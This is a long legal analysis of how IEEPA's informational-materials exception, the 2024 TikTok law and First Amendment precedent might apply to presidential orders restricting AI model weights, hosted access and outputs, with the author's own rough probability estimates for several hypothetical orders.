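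The rulings carry limited authority because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even on the same court, and because these decisions were preliminary, made quickly and on incomplete evidence. Nichols and Beetlestone decided that they had the power to review the bans, but on the central issue they found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove a violation of IEEPA. Nichols also found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on the APA claim about a sale. Beeler made a weaker finding on the First Amendment claim, that it raised serious questions. The TikTok plaintiffs' claims about free speech, due process and the taking of property remained undecided.

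The two TikTok rulings are still persuasive. Judges Nichols and Beetlestone, appointed by Presidents Trump and Obama respectively, reached the same result by different reasoning within weeks of each other. No court has since rejected their conclusion that cutting off a platform's suppliers can amount to indirect regulation of what the platform carries. A government lawyer defending a ban on a foreign AI app would probably spend little time arguing that the ban regulates only Apple and Google. The more promising argument is that an AI model differs from a service for exchanging people's videos, a distinction the 2020 rulings barely address.

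### Congress passes its own law

Before Congress dealt with TikTok by name, it considered two bills that would have changed the general rules, but neither became law. In March 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the DATA Act, which would have removed sensitive personal data from the protection of the informational-materials exception. The same month, a group of senators introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have given Commerce a new power, separate from IEEPA, over foreign technology.

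In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a narrower measure, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Congress then added a revised version to a foreign aid package, which Biden signed on 24 April. The law bars app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sells it, which is much the same method as Ross's list. It gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, and allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced.

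Congress also avoided the problems that had defeated the earlier ban. The new law does not depend on an emergency or on IEEPA, so IEEPA's informational-materials exception does not apply. It allows TikTok to avoid the ban through a sale, which addresses Nichols's objection that the government had ignored an alternative. Challenges had to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so trial judges around the country could not issue another series of injunctions. This left challengers with mainly constitutional arguments, and the Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment challenge in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025.

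A challenger to an AI order could argue that Congress would not have needed this law if IEEPA already allowed the president to ban an app. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators may have just wanted to avoid more years of litigation. More significantly, Congress had before it a proposal to narrow the exception and left the text unchanged.

The 2024 law gives a president little help against foreign AI models. It covers TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, and it lets the president designate other apps controlled by a company from a foreign adversary. But the company must run a service with more than a million monthly users on which people can view content that other users have created or shared. A chatbot that shows people only their own conversations probably does not qualify, and neither does a file of weights on Hugging Face. A president trying to remove DeepSeek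 from the American market would therefore probably have to use IEEPA, with the exception still in force, or ask Congress for another law.

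## Applying the exception to weights, hosted access and outputs

The 2020 TikTok cases involved videos that people had made. In a case about an AI model, a court would first have to decide what the developer is sending across the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the dangerous content it can produce and from access to the running model. The paper draws this distinction for export-control law, but it matters just as much under IEEPA, because the informational-materials exception protects the import and export of information and does not mention services.

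### Published weights

Weights record what a network learned in training, so a developer can plausibly call them information in the ordinary sense. The exception covers "any information" in any format, sent by any medium, for money or for free. A download from Hugging Face by someone abroad fits that wording.

It would also satisfy OFAC's narrower rule, which protects only material that is "fully created and in existence" when the parties make their deal. The developer finishes training before uploading the file. Everyone who downloads it gets the same weights, so they are mass-produced, unlike the tailored chemical-engineering software in *Amirnazmi*. A downloader may retrain them later, but that doesn't make the original file unfinished. Meta would lose this argument if it agreed to train a special version for a bank in Dubai, or took payment now for next year's model.

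The government would reply that weights are a kind of machinery. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* briefly makes this point in its discussion of free speech, calling weights "purely functional rather than communicative" because they control what a computer does and humans cannot read them. The Justice Department's 2025 definition excludes technical and functional data, so it would leave weights out for much the same reason.

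Whether a person can read the file is a poor test, though, because nobody can read a phonograph record or a CD ROM without a machine, and both are on the statutory list. The government could reply that a record player reproduces a song somebody recorded, whereas a model writes sentences that nobody put into the file. The difference is real, but the statute doesn't require information to come out of a machine in the form it went in. Researchers also examine weights to find out how a model works, so a few specialists do learn something from them.

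Judges may worry more about the consequences of treating every useful file as information. The president could then apparently not use IEEPA to stop an American from selling missile-guidance software to Iran. The developer could answer that the export-control exclusion covers dangerous technical exports. But the exclusion doesn't cover imports, and its reach has been uncertain since 2018. A judge who wanted to let the president block foreign spyware would have to read "information" more narrowly.

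The developer has another argument under OFAC's Iran regulations, which exclude software from the exemption if it is subject to Commerce's export rules. *Existing Authorities* explains that those rules generally do not cover software or data that is available to the public without restrictions on redistribution. Weights under a permissive licence could therefore fall outside OFAC's exclusion. The argument is weaker if the licence limits redistribution, and weaker still if the order comes before the weights are uploaded, because they are not yet public.

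The foreign-property requirement also makes this test a problem for the government. To show that IEEPA applies to an upload at all, the government has to stress that foreigners will download the file, since nobody abroad otherwise has an interest in it. But a foreign download is an export, which the exception protects. Downloads by Americans from an American server are not exports, but IEEPA would not reach them because they involve no foreign property.

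The exception probably covers a finished set of published weights (about 65% confidence). No court has ruled on the question, and *Amirnazmi* only assumed that software could qualify.

### Code and research papers

A research paper is the easiest case because it is a publication, the first item on the statutory list, and it exists before anyone posts it. Even the Justice Department's definition, which is limited to expressive material, would normally include it. An order against releasing "the model and all related documents" would therefore be invalid to the extent that it stopped the paper from going abroad. This is a problem for a government worried about foreign rivals, because a detailed account of a new training method might help a well-funded laboratory more than a copy of one model would.

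The case for exempting source code is stronger than the case for exempting weights, because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, argues that software conveys ideas and technical know-how as well as making machines work. EFF's argument was about free speech, but it also helps show that code is information. OFAC already accepts that some software can qualify for the exception. The exception probably protects finished, published code (about 75% confidence), though the government could object that code also makes a computer do something.

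OFAC's 2003 ruling on databases left technical and customer support outside the exception. A president could therefore forbid Meta's engineers from helping a company in Shanghai install and tune a model, even if the exception lets that company download the weights.

### Hosted access: information or a computing service

A subscriber to a hosted model receives its answers but never its weights. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. According to the Harvard Law Review, export-control law has treated cloud computing as a service. If a court also treated hosted access as a service under IEEPA, the president could forbid it much as he can forbid an American engineer to work for an Iranian oil company.

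The way providers charge supports this view. A business customer usually pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes, which roughly tracks the use of the provider's chips, so the customer is buying much the same thing as someone who rents a processor by the hour. The provider would answer that a newspaper's price also covers its presses, that the exception protects commercial exports, and that what crosses the border is text, however much machinery was needed to produce it.

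A developer's lawyers would have to be careful with these arguments, because they would be describing hosted access differently under each statute. Anthropic would want to say that hosted access is only a service when contesting an export-control order, and that it exports information when contesting an IEEPA order. Both can be true, since the weights stay in the country while the answers go abroad, but a judge may be sceptical of a company that emphasises whichever description suits the case. The government has the same difficulty in reverse, since it told Anthropic in June 2026 to treat foreign access as an export but would prefer to call the same access a service under IEEPA.

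OFAC has already banned some hosted software as a service. The Harvard Law Review mentions that OFAC's Russia sanctions extend to certain "cloud-based services". OFAC announced that ban in June 2024, and it took effect that September. It stops Americans from providing people in Russia with online access to enterprise management software, such as programs for tracking customers and supplies, and to design and manufacturing software. An engineer in Moscow can't subscribe to an American design program, even though she would receive only drawings and calculations.

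The ban helps the government because it rests on IEEPA and applies to software that responds to its user. If OFAC can cut off a hosted program that returns a drawing of a pump, it can argue that it may also cut off a hosted model that returns a description of one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because companies use enterprise software mainly to process their own records, while many people use a chatbot to learn things they didn't know. No court appears to have tested the ban against the exception, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to accept OFAC's view that hosted software is a service.

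A customer can tell some hosted models to log in to a server, install a program and fix whatever fails. The provider's computers then send commands to the customer's machines, which is much closer to hiring a technician than to buying a book. A president who banned only this kind of use for foreign customers would have a considerably stronger legal position than one who also banned the chatbot.

### Answers that do not exist when the customer pays

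OFAC's rule about uncreated works is a serious problem for hosted access. When the bank in Frankfurt buys a subscription, the answers it will receive don't exist yet. The model writes each one to fit a question an employee asks later. The government would argue this is material made to a buyer's specifications, which *Amirnazmi* allows OFAC to regulate.

The government could also cite the case of Virgil Griffith, whose cryptocurrency talk in North Korea prosecutors treated as a service. A model that explains how to reorganise a bank's loan records is more like a consultant than a library. OFAC's ruling on databases also supports this comparison, since the search function it exempted generated no new text.

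The developer could reply that a model is interactive but not customised, since OpenAI offers the same finished model to everybody. This is only partly convincing, because the bank is using the model on a computer in another country and still receives new text.

The statutory list gives the developer a better argument, because it has included "news wire feeds" since 1994. A newspaper that subscribes to a news agency is paying for reports of events that have not happened yet, so the reports cannot exist on the date of the contract. If the exception required every item to exist by then, it would protect almost nothing that a feed subscriber pays for. Congress evidently thought that at least some information could qualify before it was written.

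OFAC can account for that example by saying that a news agency sends the same reports to all its subscribers. Subscribers to a prepaid magazine, which OFAC's regulations also allow, all receive the same content too. Judge Beetlestone's similar distinction in the TikTok case also counts against exempting a chatbot, which usually sends each answer to a single person. But her reason for the distinction, the small effect on the general exchange of ideas, does not apply to a ban that would end millions of conversations at once.

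Another reason the TikTok rulings are only moderately helpful to a hosted-model developer is that TikTok carried other people's material, whereas OpenAI's servers generate the material they send. This difference shouldn't matter under the text, since the exception doesn't specify who must have created the information, and a news agency also writes what it sends. But the developer loses TikTok's most sympathetic argument, that the government was stopping people from hearing each other.

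The questions users send to a hosted model are human writing. When an American types a question into DeepSeek's app, she exports her own words to China, sometimes along with a document she has written. Those words exist before she sends them, and nobody made them to order, so a ban on a foreign app would stop some exports that satisfy even OFAC's rule. A ban on serving foreigners would likewise stop their questions from coming in. This argument is untested, and a judge may think a question to a machine is only an instruction for operating it.

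### Prose, pictures, exploit code and weapon instructions

Most outputs, once generated, resemble items on the exception's list. An essay is a publication, and a generated picture is close to a photograph or an artwork, although OFAC's customs-tariff definition of artworks may exclude it. The Harvard Law Review describes both the model and its outputs as "arguably informational materials", and a company that sued over the June 2026 order takes the same view. A user in Frankfurt who saves a report and emails it to New York is sending a finished document. An order banning imports of any text generated by DeepSeek would almost certainly violate the exception, so a practical order would have to target the production of answers instead.

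Exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, is harder to classify. A security engineer can read it to understand the flaw, and a criminal can run it to break in. It is information under the broad reading of the exception, however it is used, but functional and therefore unprotected under the Justice Department's narrow reading. Because the code has both uses, a court that adopted the narrow reading would have to decide whether to look at the code, the customer or the reason for the request.

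Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than most exploit code, but they fit the words of the exception more easily because they are ordinary sentences that tell a person how to do something, as a chemistry textbook does. Section 1702(b)(3) does not distinguish harmless from harmful information, and it leaves harmful exports to the espionage and export-control laws. The Justice Department could call such instructions "technical", but the same standard would let it ban repair manuals.

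The danger of an answer is therefore a weak reason to deny that it is information. The government would do better to argue that producing the answer is a service. That argument applies equally to a poem and a recipe for nerve gas, so the court wouldn't have to decide which texts deserve protection.

### Whether a ban on the service regulates the answers

If a court accepts that hosted access is a service but that the answers are information, the developer could rely on the word "indirectly". Closing the Frankfurt bank's account stops the bank from receiving answers, just as removing TikTok from app stores stopped people from receiving videos.

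Under Nichols's approach, the result would depend on the order's aim. If Commerce said it was cutting off foreigners' access because the model explains how to break into power stations, its aim would be to keep those explanations from them. The order would then be controlling information, even though it is addressed to a business. The same would be true of an order meant to stop Moonshot from collecting answers and training its own model on them, since the government would want to withhold the answers themselves.

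Commerce would be safer citing other aims, such as denying a hostile army the use of American computing power or stopping the model from carrying out attacks itself on a customer's instructions. The loss of harmless answers would then be incidental. But the danger of what the model tells people is often the reason that persuades officials to act, and under Nichols's test, that reason would count against them.

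Under Beetlestone's effects-based approach, an order closing a few hundred accounts in one country might do too little to trigger the exception. That reasoning would not apply to a ban on every foreign customer of OpenAI.

None of this helps the developer if OFAC's timing rule removes the answers from the exception, because the act does not restrict indirect regulation of unprotected material. Nichols criticised that rule, but the *Amirnazmi* court upheld it. The outcome for hosted access probably depends more on whether a later court follows Nichols or *Amirnazmi* than on anything specific to AI.

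### What Commerce did about Kaspersky

The most relevant ban under an IEEPA-based rule since the TikTok cases is the Department of Commerce's ban on Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, issued under the 2019 supply-chain emergency. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021. Commerce sent Kaspersky a preliminary decision in October 2023 and issued its *Final Determination* (2024) the following June.

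The ban covered Kaspersky's antivirus programs, its other cybersecurity products, and other companies' products that contained Kaspersky software. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for these products. From 29 September, it also had to stop sending updates to existing customers and stop running its Security Network, which collected data about suspicious files, on American computers. The ban on resale and licensing for resale took effect the same day.

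Commerce easily found a foreign interest. A Russian company held the rights to the software, a Swiss subsidiary sold licences to Americans, and the American company belonged to a British one with headquarters in Moscow. Commerce thought the software was dangerous because antivirus programs have access to everything on a machine, so Russia could use them to copy files, plant malicious code or withhold an update before an attack. Commerce said it didn't matter how good the programs were at finding viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and its technical controls, but Commerce thought employees in Russia would still have access.

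Commerce's published decision to ban Kaspersky does not mention the informational-materials exception. It records that Kaspersky objected to the ban, but Commerce put its detailed answers in a confidential appendix, so the public does not know whether Kaspersky raised the exception or how Commerce responded. No court appears to have ruled on the ban. The ban therefore shows how Commerce uses its power, but not whether the exception allows that use.

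Commerce did let Kaspersky go on selling threat-intelligence reports, security training and consulting that were "purely informational or educational in nature". That exemption resembles the statutory exception, though the decision doesn't give the statute as the reason. But the ban covered updates to the program's list of known viruses, which are also information in the ordinary sense. Commerce in effect separated information that people read from information that a computer acts on. By that standard, DeepSeek could publish its research papers in the United States but perhaps not its weights.

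The comparison between Kaspersky and DeepSeek is weak for downloaded weights. An antivirus program runs constantly, has access to every file and receives updates from its maker, while downloaded weights do none of this. Someone who runs them on a computer with no internet connection sends nothing back to China. DeepSeek's app is closer to Kaspersky because it sends users' questions to the company's servers, but data collection was also one of the justifications that failed to save the TikTok ban. Commerce would have a stronger case if it could show that a model wrote sabotaged code for American customers.

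The Department of Commerce has since made its general rule easier to apply to AI. Its final rule of December 2024 includes artificial intelligence among the technologies the department may review and drops a threshold of one million users or units. The rule covers technology that people receive for free, and it defines importation as bringing technology into the country "regardless of the means of conveyance, including via electronic transmission", so a download counts as importation.

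Challengers could use that definition against the government. If downloading DeepSeek's weights is an importation under the ban, Commerce could hardly argue that it is not one under the exception. The dispute would then be about whether the weights are information. Several people had asked Commerce to exempt transactions involving information in the public domain, and it refused without discussing IEEPA's exception. But an agency's regulations cannot go beyond the statute that authorizes them. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Updates ICTS Regulations with New App Controls*, a law firm's commentary on an earlier change to the same regulations, made this point about apps that arguably carry informational materials.

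The rule does let Commerce allow a transaction on conditions instead of banning it completely. For example, Commerce could let Americans use DeepSeek's models only on servers that an American company controls. It would have to serve DeepSeek with a preliminary decision and give it at least 30 days to reply, and it would normally have 180 days to finish. These steps would also make it harder to argue that Commerce had ignored a milder measure, as it did with TikTok.

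By mid-October 2026 there was little sign that the government would use these powers against Chinese models, although it was reportedly considering curbs in July. The nearest comparable measure under the same emergency is a rule on connected cars, which took effect in March 2025. Starting with model-year 2027 cars, it restricts Chinese and Russian software that links a car to outside networks or drives it. Commerce exempted most open-source software, but its definition of the term refers to human-readable source code, so an exemption in the same words would not clearly cover open weights.

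### One model released in two ways

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in March. It either posts the weights, which people in 50 countries download, or keeps the weights in Virginia and sells subscriptions in those countries. In April the president forbids the company to supply the model abroad.

| | Posted weights | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the United States | One file, identical for everyone | A separate answer to each question |
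| Whether it existed at the time of the deal | Yes | The model did, but the answers did not |
| Closest comparison | A disc of data | A news feed, or a consultant's advice |
| What the order can still stop | New downloads from the company or its host | All further foreign use |
| Chance that the exception defeats the order | About 65% | About 35% |

The exception does not distinguish between countries. If it protects a file of model weights, it protects a download in Iran as well as one in Canada, unless the export-control exclusion applies. For a subscription to a hosted model, the president could probably vary the rules by country, banning service to Iran, licensing it for Canada, and making a third country's licence depend on test results.

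The same answer can also have a different legal status depending on whether the model is downloaded or hosted. If a company in Lyon runs the downloaded weights, its own computer generates the answer in France, and nothing leaves the United States at that point. If the company subscribes to the hosted model instead, an American server generates the answer and exports it. In either case, if the company pays the developer to retrain the model on French tax law, the retraining is a made-to-order service, and OFAC's rule leaves such services open to regulation.

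The exception gives the most protection to published weights, even though nobody can recall them, and the least to hosted access, which a provider can switch off. Congress arrived at this result because it was thinking of books, which are also finished objects that a publisher can't take back, and not because it had judged the risks. A company worried about an IEEPA order might conclude that posting the weights is legally safer than selling access, which is presumably the opposite of what the government would want.

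### How the five orders fare against the exception

These percentages are rough judgments of how likely each order is to survive a challenge based on this exception alone.

**A domestic halt has about a 65% chance of surviving this test.** The exception doesn't protect OpenAI's sales to Americans, because nothing crosses the border. For foreign customers, the halt bans a hosted service, and OFAC's timing rule favours the government. The chance would be much lower if OpenAI planned to publish the weights. The order very probably fails the first test, so surviving this one would be of little use to the government.

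An open-weight ban has about a 35% chance of surviving in court. Meta's file is complete, identical for everyone and ready to send, so the government needs a court to hold either that functional data isn't information or that the export-control exclusion still applies. It could improve its chances slightly by exempting the research paper and source code from the ban. The 35% estimate is uncertain because one appeals court ruling on weights could raise or lower it substantially.

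An order cutting off foreign access to a hosted model has about a 65% chance of being upheld, because the government can call hosted access a service and cite OFAC's Russia ban as precedent. The chance rises to perhaps 70% if the order names only a few countries, and falls if it covers every foreigner, because that would restrict the exchange of information much more. The order is also more likely to be upheld if it covers automated work on customers' computers rather than what the model tells people.

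**A ban on a foreign model would have about a 45% chance of surviving in court if it covered the app and 35% if it covered the weights.** Removing DeepSeek's app is legally similar to removing TikTok, except that the model writes the answers. Americans' own questions also cross the border, and officials would be tempted to cite propaganda and data collection, the reasons that failed in 2020. A ban based only on evidence of sabotage might have a 55% chance. For the weights, Kaspersky is a useful example of Commerce's practice, but no court has endorsed that practice, and the export-control exclusion can't support a ban because it doesn't cover imports. If a copy is already on an American server, downloading it is not an importation, so the exception may not protect the download directly. However, DeepSeek's interest in that copy may also be too weak for the act to apply.

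The cloud identification rule has about a 95% chance of surviving a challenge under the exception. Amazon would be renting out chips, which is a service on almost any view. The rule requires Amazon to identify its customers and report large training runs, but it does not stop customers from sending data in or taking finished models out. A challenge would become plausible only if Commerce used the reports to block customers because of what their models might output.

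## Third test: the First Amendment

An order that passes the first two tests can still violate the First Amendment, which applies to presidential orders under IEEPA as it does to all federal action. The amendment could therefore protect a developer that the informational-materials exception does not, such as one selling only to Americans, if the order restricts what Americans say or read.

Judges usually decide the statutory question first. If they can hold that the president exceeded the powers IEEPA grants, they avoid a constitutional ruling that Congress could not change. Both judges in the 2020 TikTok cases ruled on the statute, but Judge Beeler based her WeChat injunction on free speech.

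Sometimes the statutory claim isn't ready to decide, as happened in lawsuits over IEEPA sanctions tied to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In her *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Nancy Torresen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine acknowledged the usual practice but doubted that the IEEPA claim was ripe, because nothing yet showed that officials would ignore the exception. Courts relax the ripeness requirement for free speech claims, since people may stay silent for fear of prosecution. In a similar case in New York, the plaintiffs dropped their IEEPA claim after OFAC wrote the exception into its regulations. A clause like that would matter less in an order that named a particular model, because it would be clear what the government meant to stop.

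### How courts test a restriction on speech

A judge first asks whether the measure restricts speech at all. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close an adult bookshop where customers were meeting prostitutes. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the owner because prostitution has nothing to do with expression.

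If a measure restricts speech, the government's burden depends on whether the measure is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule, such as a ban on songs about a war, targets speech because of its topic or message. It faces strict scrutiny, which few rules survive because the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on noise after 11 pm, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A rule that looks neutral still counts as content-based if officials adopted it because they disliked a message.

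Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security.

A requirement to get a licence before publishing is also a prior restraint, but it can be constitutional if it has enough safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The Court is more lenient with content-neutral permits, such as those for rallies in a park, though officials still need clear standards for refusing them.

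### Encryption code in the 1990s

The main precedents on software come from a dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them. American export rules required a licence to send most encryption software abroad, and posting it on the open internet counted as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, as the case was first known, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one in May 1999. It held that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards.

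The court then withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein* when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Politech (2000), a technology mailing list, describes the decision as vacated. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) incorrectly says that the government withdrew the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding anywhere, though its reasoning may still persuade a judge.

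Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had more lasting success. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The trial judge upheld the export rules because he thought the code's function outweighed its expression.

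In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) reversed that decision for the federal appeals court covering Ohio and three other states. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The First Amendment therefore protects source code, and its ability to operate a machine matters only when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but sent the case back because the evidence didn't settle whether it did here and the rules had changed.

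Neither court ruled on anything like weights. Both protected source code because programmers write it for each other to read. Weights are produced by a training process, and nobody can read them as language. A closer comparison is object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Martin described object code without deciding whether the First Amendment protects it. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as refusing to protect it, and they conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

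That conclusion is reasonable for an order about what the file does when it runs, but less convincing for an order about what the model says. Developers train their models to take a certain tone, refuse some requests and handle political topics in particular ways. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech, and a developer could argue that its training choices are speech too. A president who allowed a release only if the model was politically neutral would have a serious First Amendment problem, even if the weights had no protection.

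### What the Supreme Court decided about TikTok

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market. They ruled a week after oral argument and stressed that their decision was narrow.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. The law regulated who controlled a company, and TikTok's lawyers could not cite a case that treated such a rule as a direct restriction on expression. But the Court accepted that losing TikTok would burden its 170 million American users. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that earlier cases left no doubt that the First Amendment applied.

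The government argued that the law was needed because China could use TikTok to collect Americans' personal data and secretly manipulate what they watched. The Court relied on the first reason and applied intermediate scrutiny, because preventing data collection is unrelated to the message of any video. The second reason was more difficult because it concerned content, and the Court avoided it by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was pleased that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument, because he thought that what the government called covert manipulation could also be described as editorial discretion.

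TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court replied that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, and that lawmakers may act on reasonable inferences about national security before any harm occurs. The government did not have to choose the least restrictive measure, as long as its choice was not substantially broader than necessary.

The law had advantages over the 2020 orders besides avoiding IEEPA's limits. It followed years of negotiation with ByteDance, and because it allowed a sale, the Court could call it a conditional ban. In defending an order under IEEPA, the government could not claim the same deference to Congress's findings about a particular company. The president could argue that Congress endorsed emergency action in general by passing IEEPA, but that endorsement is much less specific than a vote on TikTok.

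*Garland* would help the government most against DeepSeek's app, because Commerce could cite data collection. The ruling gives much less support for a ban on downloaded weights, where Commerce could not cite data collection, or for any order against OpenAI, which no foreign adversary controls. The Court also said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

Evidence could also be a difficulty. In *Garland*, the Court relied only on the public record, not on the classified material the government submitted, and Gorsuch objected to secret evidence in general. An order that depended on classified tests of a model's hacking ability would therefore also need a good public explanation.

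### Americans who help the International Criminal Court

The ICC litigation is the most recent test of how the First Amendment applies to IEEPA sanctions. In February 2025 Trump issued an order sanctioning the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. The order also forbids anyone to provide "services" to a sanctioned person or for that person's benefit. This could bar an American lawyer from giving Khan's staff advice, training or a legal brief.

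In January 2021, Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York blocked the government from enforcing an earlier, nearly identical order from 2020 against four law professors and a legal centre. The government did not appeal, and Biden then revoked the order.

Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued in Maine to challenge the new order. Smith had given the prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya of Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan worked on sexual violence in Afghanistan. Judge Torresen ruled for them on 18 July 2025. She found that the order would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the government could not explain how helping the office with Myanmar endangered American or Israeli personnel. Her injunction protects only the two plaintiffs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump* listed no appeal as of June 2026, though the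 government had asked the court to dismiss the case.

Twelve days later, in *Rona v. Trump*, Furman (2025) applied strict scrutiny and granted a permanent injunction to two law professors in New York. The SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons* explains that he considered the restriction content-based because it let the professors speak freely unless their speech had the function or purpose of benefiting the prosecutor.

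Furman went further on 23 November 2026, when he made a temporary injunction permanent and extended it to everyone, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). Two advocacy groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now and the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, had won the temporary injunction in October, and it protected only them. The permanent injunction also covers sharing information with three sanctioned Palestinian groups and with Francesca Albanese, a sanctioned UN official. The extension to everyone will be hard to defend on appeal because *Trump v. CASA* generally limits injunctions to relief for the people who sued. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that Furman gave the parties until 1 December to propose wording for the final order.

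On the same day, Furman ruled against three ICC judges who argued that IEEPA did not authorize Trump to issue the order behind the sanctions against them. He let them continue with a separate claim that the Secretary of State had acted arbitrarily. The two rulings are consistent, because a president may have the power to freeze a foreigner's property but not to stop Americans from speaking to that person.

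Albanese's own case shows that a First Amendment challenge depends heavily on who is speaking. She is an Italian citizen who lives in Tunisia, and her husband and daughter challenged the sanctions in Washington. Judge Richard Leon blocked them in May 2026. According to Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026), he rejected the government's claim that it was regulating conduct, and thought her property and professional ties in the United States were enough for the First Amendment to apply.

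The federal appeals court in Washington temporarily reinstated the sanctions on 22 May, and in June it suspended Leon's injunction while the appeal continues. Townhall's *Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official Go Into Effect* (2026), a column by a group that supported the government in court, quotes a concurring opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. The Supreme Court said much the same about foreign organisations in *Garland*.

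An AI developer could use these cases against the foreign cut-off, which is also a ban on services. The bank in Frankfurt has no First Amendment rights in Germany, but Anthropic could claim that the order restricts Anthropic's own speech to the bank. It would cite Torresen to argue that the order is too broad, because closing every foreign account when only some foreigners are hackers would also stop many harmless conversations.

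The government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful ways to settle disputes. The ban left Americans free to speak independently about those groups, and Congress had found that any contribution to them helped terrorism. An order against serving a named hacking group or a foreign army would be similar to that ban, but an order against serving all Germans would not.

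If Commerce narrows an order to forbid only answers about breaking into computers, the order stops less speech but singles out a topic, which makes strict scrutiny more likely. Commerce could more safely limit the order to certain customers, or to automated work that the model carries out on other people's machines.

### Whether a model's answers count as speech

A developer who relies on the First Amendment has to explain whose speech the model produces. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court ruled on the question.

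Justice Barrett had raised a similar doubt in *Moody*. She agreed that the First Amendment protects a platform that uses an algorithm to apply its own editorial rules, but she was less sure about a platform that relies on an AI system to determine what counts as hateful. A court would find it harder to identify a person whose choice it was protecting as the platform left more of that judgment to the model.

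The user is easier to identify as a speaker. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, because the model is their tool. Someone who asks Claude to draft a letter to a senator is speaking when she sends it. Courts have also protected the means of speaking. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The analogy is weaker for a model that people also use for bookkeeping and debugging. Such a model is more like electricity, which the government may tax even though newspapers need it. EFF goes further than Mark and Scher, arguing that free expression requires access to tools like these.

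People also have a right to receive information, even from a foreigner who has no First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wanted to use DeepSeek could cite that case without proving that DeepSeek, or its model, was speaking. The government would reply that the right requires a speaker, and that a reader has no constitutional right to a machine's output. The Supreme Court has not resolved this, but Conway's ruling suggests judges may find the users' claim easier to accept than the developer's.

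The danger of a model's answers does not settle the First Amendment question either. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The case is the best precedent for blocking weapon instructions in advance, but the judge had considered a single article, while an order halting a model's release would cover everything the model might say to anyone.

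### A dangerous function or a licence to publish

The government's best case would be that some models can break into computers with little human help, and that the order regulates this ability the way a safety rule regulates a car. The government would leave the model's opinions and explanations out of its argument.

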